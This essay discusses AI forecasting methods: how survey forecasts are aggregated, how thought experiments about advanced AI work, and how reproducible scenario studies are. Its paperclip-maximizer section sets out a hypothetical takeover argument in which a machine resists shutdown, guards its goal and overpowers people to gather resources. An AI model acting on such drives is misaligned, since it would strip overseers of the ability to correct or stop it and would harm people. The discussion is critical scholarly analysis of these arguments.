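Each respondent had supplied three points, but the team needed a probability for every year. To fill in the rest, they fitted a gamma distribution, a family of curves often used for waiting times. Its cumulative curve rises from zero toward 100%, with a long tail of late dates. Two numbers set its shape and scale, and a computer picks the pair that brings the curve closest to the three points. In the fixed-probabilities format, the median answers for HLMI were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. A gamma curve with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of about 17 years fits these answers well, reaching 10% after roughly 5 years, 50% after 20 and 90% after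 53.

Many people's answers don't fit a gamma curve exactly, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can't pass through every possible set of three points. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data and judged more than 15% of the fits extremely poor. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve implied 99.98%. When Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through every point, the combined forecast barely moved, perhaps because most of the original fits were acceptable.

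In the last step, which matters more, Grace and colleagues averaged the probabilities from all the individual curves for each year. The 2047 date is the year this average reached 50%, which may differ from the date the middle respondent would give. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 90%, 40% and 35%. The average is 55%, so the group's 50% date falls before 2040, even though two of the three think HLMI probably won't arrive by 2040.

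Adamczewski made different choices, including using the median probability for each year instead of the mean, and pooling the answers about tasks (HLMI) with those about occupations (full automation of labor), reasoning that the two questions are nearly equivalent. The pooled forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. These choices move the headline date by 26 years using the same survey answers. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean here, and moderate confidence in the pooling.

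Adamczewski's firmest recommendation is to show how far people disagree. For 2048, a quarter of respondents put the chance of full automation below 1% and another quarter put it above 60%. The published graph of the 2023 results has a narrow shaded band around the average curve. The band shows how precisely the survey measured the average, but a casual reader could mistake it for the range of opinion. With ten times as many respondents, the band would be narrower, however much they disagreed.

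Secondhand accounts tend to omit details like these. Language models drafted most of the RAND review by Sarma and colleagues, with people directing and checking the text. The review gives the survey's dates correctly but states that full automation of labor "requires not just capability but also economic deployment." Grace and colleagues had told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both occupations and tasks. The much later date for occupations (2116 in the 2023 round) therefore can't simply reflect the time the economy would need to adopt the technology.

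### Five forecasts, three group answers

The rule for combining forecasts can matter even more when the question is about a small probability. If five people put the chance of some AI disaster at 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 60%, the median is 5% but the mean is 17.6%.

The mean is 88 / 5 = 17.6%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%. A third rule uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so that 20% becomes 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. To find the geometric mean of the odds, multiply the *n* people's odds together, take the *n*th root, and convert the result back into a probability:

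$$\bar{o}=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/n},\qquad \bar{p}=\frac{\bar{o}}{1+\bar{o}}$$

The five odds are 0.0101, 0.0204, 0.0526, 0.25 and 1.5. Their product is about 0.00000407, and the fifth root of that is 0.0835. The group probability is 0.0835 / 1.0835, or 7.7%.

Now suppose the most optimistic person says 0.01% and not 1%.

| Rule | Lowest answer is 1% | Lowest answer is 0.01% |
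|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 17.6% | 17.4% |
| Median | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 7.7% | 3.2% |

When the optimist becomes a hundred times more confident, the mean hardly changes, the median doesn't change at all, and the geometric mean of odds falls by more than half. Which result is best depends on why the optimist's answer is so extreme. If it's based on strong evidence, using the mean or median loses most of that information. But if the optimist is just overconfident, the geometric mean lets one careless answer change the group's estimate a lot. A single answer of 0% would make it zero. Many respondents to the AI Impacts survey answered 0% or 100%, which is one reason Adamczewski couldn't use the geometric mean of odds on the survey data.

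Averaging the years instead of the probabilities doesn't help. When people were asked in the fixed-probabilities format how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to become 90% likely, the median answer was 50 years, but the mean was about 457,000 years because a few people had effectively said "never."

The choice between mean and median also affects published results. In the December 2024 round, one question asked for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Portfolio.hu reports that the mean answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Across three versions of the question combined, 26% of respondents put the chance at 25% or more.

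### Ask, argue, ask again

AI Impacts survey respondents answer once, alone, in about 15 minutes. Structured elicitation protocols give participants more time and let them learn what the others know. The oldest is Delphi, the RAND technique of repeated questionnaires. A more recent one is IDEA, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate."

Five specialists might use IDEA to forecast the longest software task that AI will be able to complete reliably two years from now. Each first studies the question and privately writes down a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. A facilitator then shows the group all the estimates without names, and the specialists discuss why they differ. One may have taken "reliably" to mean half the time and another 99% of the time, in which case they were answering different questions. Someone else may know of a test result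 the rest haven't seen. Afterward everyone answers again in private, and the facilitator averages the second set of answers.

Making the first estimates in private keeps people from anchoring on whoever speaks first or is most senior, and making the final ones in private means nobody has to give in to the group. The discussion in between is meant to pool evidence and clear up misreadings, so the panel can succeed without reaching agreement.

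These protocols normally count everyone equally. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk analysis, developed an alternative that weights experts by performance. Along with the real question, the experts answer test questions whose answers only the organizer knows. For each one, they give a range that they are 90% sure contains the true value. Over 20 test questions, about 18 of an expert's ranges should contain the true value. An expert with only 8 such ranges gets little or no weight, and among the well-calibrated experts, those with narrower ranges count for more. If one expert with a weight of 0.8 says 10% and another with a weight of 0.2 says 40%, the group forecast is 16%. With equal weights it would be 25%.

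Good test questions are hard to find for advanced AI. An organizer can ask about chip sales or recent benchmark scores, but high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has never arrived, so there are no past cases to ask about. Someone who knows the chip market well may still have poor judgment about HLMI. Recruiting superforecasters also relies on past performance, but more loosely. Their records come mostly from political and economic questions, and the organizer usually gives their forecasts equal weight.

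The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 to get 80 experts and 89 superforecasters to learn from each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues describe the design in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). Participants first forecast alone. They then worked in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, and later in mixed teams. Finally, each team read another team's written case. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout the process, which took months.

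The organizers could not reward forecasters for accuracy on questions such as whether humans will go extinct by 2100, because the outcome won't be known for decades and no one would be left to collect a prize if extinction happened. They instead offered rewards for accuracy on questions that would resolve within a couple of years, and for explanations that others found persuasive. On the distant questions, they also rewarded participants for predicting what the other forecasters would say. This gives people a reason to think carefully about those questions, though it directly rewards knowing the group's opinions.

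The two groups barely converged. Grace and colleagues quote the tournament's medians for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10.00% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14.0% |

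The AI experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters'. The exact ratio doesn't mean much, because the expert groups were small, which makes the intervals wide, and the intervals for these two groups overlap slightly. It matters more that a large gap remained after months of paid debate. The participants had read and debated the other side's case, so ignorance of it can't be the main explanation. The superforecasters may have thought that people who study AI risk professionally were bound to overrate it, and the experts may have thought that generalists were relying too much on past trends. The medians alone are compatible with either explanation.

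### A panel that answers every few weeks

A single survey or tournament records opinion at only one point in time. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), with 339 experts who answer new questions roughly every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the aim as tracking what experts and the general public believe about AI's abilities, adoption and effects, and why. Because the institute returns to the same people, a change in the median is more likely to mean that they changed their minds. AI Impacts draws a new sample for each survey, so part of any change may come from who happened to reply.

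"Expert" means something different in LEAP than in the AI Impacts survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. That mix suits questions about jobs or regulation, which AI researchers have no special training in, but it means that LEAP's median expert is not a typical AI researcher. *Wave 2* also includes answers from 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

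The institute writes many of its questions so that someone can later score the answers. One is what percentage of US work hours generative AI will assist in a given year. According to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, the answer will come from a future edition of a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, or from a similar study chosen by a panel that the institute appoints. The alternative is useful because a study can be discontinued before then. The experts forecast 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030, while the public's median for 2030 was 10%.

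Traders on a prediction market have bet on the 2027 version. Anyone who thinks an outcome is more likely than its price implies can buy it, which pushes the price up, so the price combines traders' opinions and gives more weight to those who stake more. At one point the prices implied a 14% chance that the share would be below 5%, a 38% chance of 5% to 10%, and a 21% chance of 10% to 15%. The traders' middle estimate was therefore close to the experts' 8%, and the spread of probabilities shows how unsure they were.

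Other questions are about single events, such as a Wave 2 question on the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts collected between April 20 and May 11, 2026. Panelists estimated when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it would do so this century. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. Without that assumption, anyone who thinks such AI might not arrive before 2100 would give a later date or none.

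These dates are later than the 2042 from AI Impacts, which is surprising because HLMI is the harder milestone (it also covers physical work) and the AI Impacts respondents answered more than a year earlier, when AI was much weaker. Differences in membership and question format may explain part of the gap, as may the fact that one figure comes from an averaged curve and the other from the middle panelist.

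The next wave, in May and June 2026, covered catastrophes and smaller harms. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the experts put the chance of a major AI-driven harm event by 2050 at 62% and the superforecasters at 70%. So superforecasters aren't always less worried than experts. They gave far lower odds of extinction in the 2022 tournament, but extinction is very different from a serious accident or attack.

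One LEAP question shows how easily a survey result can be misreported. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid paths for AI up to 2030 and asked panelists what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each path as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for the rapid path was 23%. The institute first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after readers objected. A panelist who gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects the whole panel to agree on what happened, would answer 23%, but so would a panelist who is certain that progress will be moderate and expects 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. The unusual question is still useful because it gives a loosely worded scenario an outcome that the institute can check by polling the panel in 2030.

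### Numbers without reasons

In some ways, people state their opinions more honestly when they use numbers. Two people can agree that an AI catastrophe is "unlikely" when one means 20% and the other means one in a million, and they find out only when they write the figures down. Someone who gives the dates by which they think an event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening also shows how unsure they are, which confident essays about the future often don't do. Because the forecasts are recorded, nobody can later claim to have expected whatever happened.

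A median doesn't show the reasoning behind the answers, as Grace and colleagues found with their own results. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it seems that they can also do every occupation, or nearly every one. Yet in 2023 the 50% date for occupations was 69 years later than the one for tasks, and in the newest round it was still 56 years later. The respondents may have seen occupations as more than bundles of tasks, or the earlier questions about surgeons and truck drivers may have changed how they were thinking. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why, and the dates and percentages they collected aren't enough to tell.

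Surveys and panels also measure only the opinions that organizers ask about. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports on another large survey of AI researchers, in which only 3% named an existential threat from AI as their biggest worry, while 11% named malicious use. These answers can be consistent with the AI Impacts results, because a researcher can see a 10% chance of catastrophe in the long run and still worry more about fraud this year.

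Organizers can also collect reasons, as the persuasion tournament did, but written explanations take far longer to read than a median and often drop out of the summary. A LEAP wave from February 2026 asked when AI would match superforecasters at forecasting. Good Judgment, a company that runs a network of superforecasters, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the institute's blog post made the superforecasters sound "bullish" while the full report was more nuanced. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but readers can check its complaint only because the full report is available.

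The missing reasoning matters most to people who have to act. A minister can't use the date 2042 to judge whether tighter controls on chip exports would delay HLMI, because the respondents never said how much their answers depended on the supply of chips. Sarma and colleagues suggest asking forecasters conditional questions, such as what date they would give if a certain policy were in force. The difference between that date and the one they would give without the policy would show how much they think the policy matters, though they would still have to explain how it works.

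## What can a thought experiment establish about advanced AI?

Unlike a survey median, a thought experiment comes with reasons, but it provides no new data and usually no numbers. Philosophers disagree about how anyone can learn about the world this way, and their answers affect how far we should trust imagined cases about AI.

### Pictures and premises

Galileo's case against Aristotle is the standard example. Aristotle held that heavy bodies fall faster than light ones. This leads to a contradiction if a light musket ball is tied to a heavy cannonball. The pair should fall faster than the cannonball alone because it weighs more, but it should also fall more slowly because the musket ball would hold the cannonball back.

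In *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism*, James Robert Brown argues that Galileo's thought experiment about falling bodies gives us knowledge of nature that didn't come from observation. Galileo used no new data to get from Aristotle's theory to a better one. The result isn't a truth of logic either, because bodies might have fallen at speeds set by their color. Tying two red balls together doesn't make a redder ball, so no contradiction would arise. Brown concludes that in a few cases we "see" a law of nature with the mind's eye, much as the logician Kurt Gödel thought we perceive mathematical truths. This kind of seeing can be mistaken, as eyesight can.

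John Norton disagrees. A thought experiment, according to Norton, in *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism*, is an ordinary argument told as a story. Pure thought can only transform what we already know, so any knowledge of the world in the conclusion must have come in through the premises, some of them unstated. On this view, Galileo's case comes down to four lines:

1. Heavier bodies fall faster than lighter ones.
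2. A slower body tied to a faster one slows it down.
3. The tied pair is heavier than the cannonball alone.
4. So the pair falls both faster and more slowly than the cannonball, which is impossible.

The argument relies on experience at line 2, which we believe because we have seen things drag on each other. The contradiction proves that lines 1 to 3 can't all be true, but we can't tell by logic alone which to give up. It also doesn't follow that everything falls at the same speed. Brown points out that in air, cannonballs land before musket balls.

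Norton proposes testing any theory of thought experiments by whether it can explain why some of them fail. Persuasive thought experiments have led to opposite conclusions, including about whether the universe is infinite. The ancient philosopher Archytas imagined standing at the edge of the universe and stretching out a hand. Either the hand goes through, so there is space beyond the edge, or something beyond the edge stops it. He concluded that the universe has no edge and must be infinite. Aristotle imagined an infinitely long pointer that starts parallel to a line and turns toward it. Once the pointer has turned at all, it crosses the line, but there is no first angle at which it does so, because it had already crossed at every smaller angle. Aristotle concluded that the pointer could never cross the line, which is absurd, and that the universe must therefore be finite.

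Each case has a bad premise. Archytas assumed that a finite space must have an edge, but a circle has a finite length and no end. Aristotle assumed that the crossing must have a first moment, but there is no smallest number above zero. Norton objects that if we simply perceived the answers, we would have no way to tell which perception had gone wrong.

Brown replies that rewriting a thought experiment as an argument doesn't prove that it worked as one. Even if someone showed that taller people always contain more molecules, we would still judge height by looking. Brown's test case is a picture proof that the numbers from 1 to *n* add up to *n*²/2 + *n*/2. Squares stacked in a staircase of 1, 2, 3 and 4 fill half of a four-by-four square plus half of each diagonal square, or 8 + 2 = 10. Norton would say that the picture abbreviates a textbook proof. When Brown asks audiences of mathematicians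 whether they see that proof in the picture, about half say yes.

Brown accepts the burden of proof, but even if Brown is right, the mind's eye is little help with AI. Häggqvist (2007), in *The A Priori Thesis*, objects that Brown's theory applies to very few thought experiments, and Brown agrees that only a small number work as Galileo's does. Thought experiments about AI are poor candidates because they depend on what engineers will build and how it will behave, which no one can see directly in a law of nature. They are best treated as arguments, with every premise written down.

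### Turning the knobs

In 1980 the philosopher of mind Daniel Dennett coined the term "intuition pump" to criticize John Searle's Chinese room. He meant a thought experiment whose details lead people to a confident reaction that they haven't reasoned their way to. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but produces fluent written answers by following rules for handling Chinese symbols. Since the person understands none of it, Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Dennett objected that readers picture a clerk with a simple rulebook, when any rules that could sustain a conversation would be enormously complex. If readers pictured that complexity, it would be less obvious to them that nothing in the whole system understands.

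Dennett used intuition pumps too, and recommended checking them by "turning the knobs," or changing one detail at a time to see whether the reaction stays the same. The check fits well with Norton's approach. Einstein imagined a physicist in an accelerating box, and Norton remarks that the box could be made of wood, steel or brass without affecting the conclusion. If changing a detail does affect the conclusion, that detail is a premise, and the author has to defend it.

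### The intelligence explosion

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt Good's case for an intelligence explosion as a formal argument so that opponents could see what they would have to deny:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. If there is such AI, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
3. If there is AI more intelligent than any person, there will soon be superintelligence, which is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.
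4. Therefore, there will be superintelligence.

David Chalmers adds "absent defeaters" to every line of his argument. Defeaters are disasters, a lack of interest, or deliberate prevention. Premise 1 has a generous deadline of "within centuries," and he uses "soon" to mean within decades.

Whether premise 2 is true depends on how people first build human-level AI. Having babies already creates human-level intelligence, but doing it better doesn't produce geniuses. Copying a human brain in software might not lead to smarter AI either, because a more exact copy wouldn't be any smarter. Machine learning is more likely to, since developers can usually improve a learning algorithm or train it for longer.

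The key premise is one that Chalmers found underlying premise 3 and named the proportionality thesis. It holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each generation of AI designs a successor that is 10% more intelligent. After 49 generations, intelligence has grown more than a hundredfold. Now suppose the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. Each generation still designs a more intelligent one, as in Good's story, but there is no explosion, because the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

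David Thorstad presses this objection hardest in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first. Each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the US in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Thorstad argues that the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so AI systems doing research would face it too. One slow step can also limit overall progress. If a tenth of a program's running time can't be reduced, the program can run at most ten times faster. Rapid growth in the past also doesn't guarantee that it will continue. A famous model from 1960 projected an infinite world population by 2026.

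Chalmers did offer evidence for the proportionality thesis. He argued that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is one observation from the very start of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful. Chalmers also conflates intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were surely more intelligent but couldn't have designed a computer.

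The best reply is to weaken the thesis. Chalmers points out that it requires only one type of AI that can keep producing better AI of the same type for perhaps 100 steps. Muehlhauser (2012) similarly requires only a program that improves itself until it vastly outperforms humans. Diminishing returns don't rule that out if they set in slowly. If the first step raises intelligence by 10% and each later percentage gain is 98% as large as the one before, intelligence eventually levels off at about 131 times its starting point.

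So the question is how quickly returns diminish, and a thought experiment can't settle that. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of Good's idea, recast it as a question about the returns from reinvesting intelligence in making more intelligence, and called this an open problem. Chan and colleagues tried to measure those returns by estimating *r*, and their estimates favor acceleration. Thorstad argues that supporters need much stronger evidence that growth would continue through many rounds of improvement, without claiming that an explosion is impossible. Measurements of *r* are the right kind of evidence, but they come from the early rounds.

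Chalmers also shows that the argument works without the word "intelligence," which some critics think doesn't refer to a single thing. It needs only one self-improving ability, such as programming, if better programmers can build still better programmers. Other abilities would then improve only to the extent that they correlate with programming. Such a correlation seems plausible for scientific reasoning but much less so for wisdom, so readers can accept the explosion and still question which abilities would grow.

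### The paperclip maximizer

In his most quoted sentence, Good wrote that the ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, includes this condition when quoting Good, but Chalmers leaves it out. Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximizer is an example of a machine that doesn't meet the condition.

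Bostrom, a philosopher, introduced the example in 2003. Someone gives a superintelligent machine the goal of making paperclips, and it turns the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories. Two later papers supplied the reasoning. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off unless its designers took special care, since a robot that is off wins no games. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom split the matter into two claims. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that a few subgoals, such as survival and acquiring resources, help with a very wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Together they give an argument like this:

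1. A machine could be far more capable than people and have only one final goal, to make as many paperclips as possible.
2. The machine always takes the action that it expects to lead to the most paperclips.
3. Staying switched on, keeping its goal, improving its abilities and gaining resources would all lead to more paperclips.
4. People might switch the machine off or change its goal, and they use land, metal and energy that it could use for paperclips.
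5. The machine could overpower people at little cost to its output.
6. Therefore, the machine would overpower people and turn whatever it could reach into paperclips.

Dennett's test of changing a thought experiment's details works well on the paperclip story. If the machine's only goal is to produce as many cures for cancer as possible, the story sounds less silly, but the argument is unchanged, because the machine would still have reason to seek laboratories, power and protection from being switched off.

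The goal's lack of an upper limit seems more important, and Bostrom varied that feature in *Superintelligence* (2014). Suppose the machine's only goal is to make at least one million paperclips. When it has finished, it might be 99.9999% sure that it counted correctly. A recount would raise that to 99.99999%. If nothing else matters to the machine, the recount is worth doing however many resources it takes, and so is building better equipment for the next one. A modest goal can therefore still lead to unlimited demand for resources.

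If the machine also has even a slight preference for leaving resources alone, it stops after a few recounts, because each one adds less certainty than the last. The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 2. Premise 3 establishes only that power would be useful. More money would help almost any student pass an exam, by paying for tutors, but few students rob banks, because they care about more than the exam and might get caught. The conclusion that the machine would take power from us follows only if it cares about one thing and can get away with anything.

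Critics have disputed both steps. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine what agents with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. Gallow found a bias toward preserving their desires, leaving less to chance and keeping later choices open, but no general bias toward the other items on Bostrom's list. The paper concludes that these biases at best weakly support the expectation of catastrophe.

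The other objection is that real AI systems may be nothing like what premise 2 describes. Machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt (2022) notes in *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* that arguments of this kind treat AI as an ideal optimizer and ignore most of what researchers know about neural networks. These networks often apply what they have learned to new situations in fairly natural ways, their behavior changes smoothly during training, and researchers can look inside them. Steinhardt doubts that notions such as "goals" and "objectives" will map cleanly onto real systems, and thinks that people who start from the ideal optimizer end up too pessimistic.

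Defenders can reply that the danger doesn't require a perfect optimizer. Omohundro described the drives as tendencies that would appear unless something counteracted them. Steinhardt also expects many AI agents to have something like a drive to gather information, depending on how developers train them. A commenter on Steinhardt's post went further, arguing that because rewards are rare in the real world, any system that learns well there must be motivated by curiosity and by gaining influence over its surroundings. The commenter also expected advanced AI to absorb largely human values from the human experience it learns from. This view accepts the convergent subgoals but denies that the alien goal in premise 1 is at all likely. It makes the argument's conclusion less certain but doesn't show that the machine would be harmless, since plenty of people with human values have sought power.

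### The optimizer as one anchor among several

Despite his criticisms, Steinhardt thinks the ideal optimizer is worth imagining. Forecasters usually extend trends from existing AI systems, but larger models often acquire abilities that nobody designed and that people would not have expected from earlier trends. Steinhardt therefore recommends using several "anchors," reference classes that resemble future AI in some broad way.

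Steinhardt's first anchor for reasoning about future AI is current machine learning systems. They are the obvious starting point, but they leave out whatever new abilities will appear. The second anchor is human beings, because future systems will presumably acquire many of the skills that people have and present systems lack. This anchor can lead researchers to assume that machines will think like people. The third is the ideal optimizer, which people find unconvincing because it resembles neither today's systems nor themselves. Steinhardt values it for that reason, since the other two anchors give an incomplete picture and a third is useful when its errors differ from theirs.

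Thought experiments can also produce new anchors. Steinhardt asks what would happen if AI agents learned mostly from the material in front of them as they worked, rather than in training. Training shapes a system gradually, and developers control what it rewards. Learning on the job is much faster. Once it dominated, an agent's behavior might depend less on what its developers had rewarded and more on whatever drives it happened to have, and the change could come suddenly. This case is more useful than the paperclip maximizer for someone testing a real system, because it gives researchers a condition to watch for (how much an agent learns after training) and a mechanism that would make the condition matter.

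Steinhardt's other anchors include animals, evolution and the economy. Steinhardt is most enthusiastic about complex systems in general, which include brains, organizations and ecosystems. There are many complex systems to compare, whereas humans are only one example of general intelligence.

Steinhardt argues that thought experiments often identify important problems but do badly on the details that engineers need to fix them. Early thought experiments featured a single AI far more powerful than any other technology of its time, while Steinhardt expects many systems with a continuous range of abilities. This difference affects the paperclip argument because premise 5 is much easier to believe when the machine has no rivals of nearly equal strength. Steinhardt concludes that a serious effort to deal with AI's risks has to be largely experimental, with thought experiments suggesting where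 to look.

### Possibilities, conflicts and dates

One coherent case is enough to refute a claim that something can't happen. Anyone who claims that a truly intelligent machine would be too sensible to fill the world with paperclips has to explain what would stop a system from being excellent at planning and indifferent to everything except paperclips. If they can't, they should stop treating the outcome as impossible, though they can still think it very unlikely.

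A thought experiment can also reveal a conflict between beliefs, as Galileo's did. Suppose someone believes that AI will soon do all AI research, that more research effort means faster progress, and that AI will go on improving at today's pace. Good's case makes it hard to hold all three beliefs at once. The person could give up one of them or add another, for instance that a shortage of computing power will cancel out the extra effort. The case doesn't show which choice is right, but each choice leads to a definite claim that other people can check.

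A thought experiment about machines designing better machines can't establish when this will happen. Vinge records that Good thought people would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Chalmers lists later estimates from people who took the idea seriously. In 1993 Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. In 1996 Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021, an estimate he later abandoned. Chalmers would have been surprised to see human-level AI before about 2040 but thought it more likely than not before 2100. They all shared the idea of machines designing better machines, but their dates differed because they made different assumptions about hardware, software and the brain. A missed date therefore doesn't count against the argument, and an accurate one would support it only slightly.

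An argument can set a lower limit on the probability of its conclusion, but only after someone assigns probabilities to its premises. Suppose a reader gives each of Chalmers's three premises a 90% chance of being true. The conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the chance of that is at most 10% + 10% + 10%, or 30%. The reader should therefore put the chance of superintelligence at 70% or more. If each premise gets only 60%, the chances of failure add up to 120%, and the argument sets no lower limit. It never sets an upper limit, because superintelligence might arrive by another route, such as enhanced human brains.

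Bostrom's thought experiment describes one possible machine, so it can't establish how common that machine's behavior would be. Even a thousand equally coherent stories about other single-minded machines wouldn't show whether one trained system in ten, or one in a million, would seize resources. To find out, researchers have to train real systems, put them in situations where seizing resources would help, and count how many do it.

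## Would a second team reach the same result?

If two laboratories train the same kind of system and count how often it seizes resources, they can compare their counts. Studies of the future are harder to check this way. Calling one "reproducible" can mean that another team could repeat the procedure, that the team would get the same output, or that an outsider could trace how the output arose.

A piece of work can be reproducible in one respect and not in another. A second team could send the AI Impacts survey out again, but it couldn't trace why a respondent gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance within 20 years. A reader can trace every step of the paperclip argument from premises to conclusion, yet two readers may still reach different verdicts because one doubts a premise.

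### Workshops and matrices

A second group can easily follow the steps of an intuitive-logics workshop, in which participants pick two uncertainties and write four stories, but it is much less likely to write the same stories. Joseph Alcamo, who first proposed pairing storylines with computer models in environmental research, admitted in 2008 that the writers' assumptions usually "remain unstated," which makes a storyline "difficult if not impossible to reproduce." Suppose an AI workshop decides that open-weight models disappear in a world of intense rivalry. The group may have had export controls, commercial secrecy or the cost of training in mind. If its report contains only the story, a second group can't check the reasoning and may well decide the opposite.

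Lloyd and Schweizer quote Alcamo in making their case for cross-impact balance (CIB), in which experts score how variables affect one another and a computer finds the self-consistent combinations. They distinguish seven meanings of "objective." Two of them describe the thing under study, which may be real and may exist independently of us. The other five describe how people study it, and Lloyd and Schweizer think CIB does better on all five:

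- **Public:** outsiders can inspect the work. CIB leaves a record of every score, while a workshop leaves finished stories and perhaps a transcript.
- **Detached:** the experts' wishes don't decide the result. It is hard to steer a whole scenario toward a favorite ending by scoring one pair of variables at a time.
- **Unbiased:** mistakes don't all lean the same way. Splitting a large judgment into small ones tends to make people's estimates more accurate.
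- **Procedural:** the outcome is the same whoever carries out the process. A computer applies one fixed rule, while a workshop's result depends on how its members get along.
- **Interactive:** the result can withstand criticism from a varied group of peers. A critic of a CIB study can revise a single score, but revising a workshop's story means bringing the group back together.

Lloyd and Schweizer call CIB virtually completely replicable. That is true of the calculation, since every team that starts from the same matrix will find the same consistent combinations. But people still choose the variables and supply the scores. In the invented example of an AI race, raising one judgment from +1 to +3 was enough to make the race inconsistent, and two panels could easily differ by that much. Lloyd and Schweizer argue from how the procedure works, not from a trial in which two panels filled in the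 same matrix. (Schweizer also co-wrote the climate studies that they use to show what CIB can do.)

Researchers can get some idea of what a second panel would find by changing the scores. Schweizer and a colleague did this in a 2012 study of the emissions scenarios that the IPCC had built with a two-by-two grid. The IPCC had not presented any of these scenarios as more likely than the others. The researchers tested 1,728 combinations, and among those that were consistent or nearly consistent, far more had high emissions than low emissions. High emissions still dominated when they repeatedly altered the scores. Sustainable futures became fully or nearly consistent only when global environmental policy had a strong influence. A second panel that chose similar variables would probably have reached the same conclusion.

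Supporters of intuitive logics can reply that reproducibility is the wrong standard. Scenario analyst Cynthia Selin holds that a scenario exercise is meant to lead to action and is irrelevant if it doesn't. The future also depends on what people decide to do, so two teams may have nothing fixed to measure. Lloyd and Schweizer illustrate this with a baseball. Physics alone determines where the ball lands if nobody interferes, but during a game a fielder may catch it.

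They answer that climate researchers need a reference case, a projection without new policies that serves as the control group does in an experiment. If the reference case is biased, so is every comparison with it. They limit this argument to scientific assessments like the IPCC's and do not judge scenarios for business planning or military strategy.

AI scenarios serve both purposes. The OECD scenarios by Hobbs and colleagues contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment, so the stricter standard seems fair for them. A ministry that runs a workshop to rehearse a crisis has less reason to care whether another ministry would have written the same scenario.

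### Three sets of AI scenarios

One informal check on AI scenarios is to compare those that different teams wrote about roughly the same question. The OECD team, the think tank CFG and the UK's GO-Science all describe how AI might develop up to about 2030. The table shows which variables each team used to distinguish its scenarios.

| Variable | CFG | OECD | GO-Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI progress | Yes | Yes, the main one | Yes |
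| Control of AI and misuse | Yes | No | Yes |
| Relations between countries | Yes | No | Yes |
| Job losses | Considered and dropped | No | Yes |
| How widely people use AI | Considered and dropped | No | Yes |

All three teams varied the pace of progress, and each set of scenarios ranges from a slowdown to a rapid acceleration. They disagreed about which social variables to include. CFG excluded job losses and rapid adoption because its rule was that parameters should be causally independent, while GO-Science made jobs and adoption two of its main uncertainties. Both choices are defensible, so another team could apply CFG's rule in good faith and end up with a different list.

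CFG acknowledges that it isn't offering a "universally replicable method" and that judgments of plausibility vary from person to person. The result also depends on when a team does the work. One of CFG's 25 original parameters was the result of the 2024 US presidential election, which a team starting a few months later would have known. GO-Science has in effect repeated its own exercise. The earlier *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* and the 2026 version both have five scenarios, but the 2026 version splits one of the original uncertainties in two.

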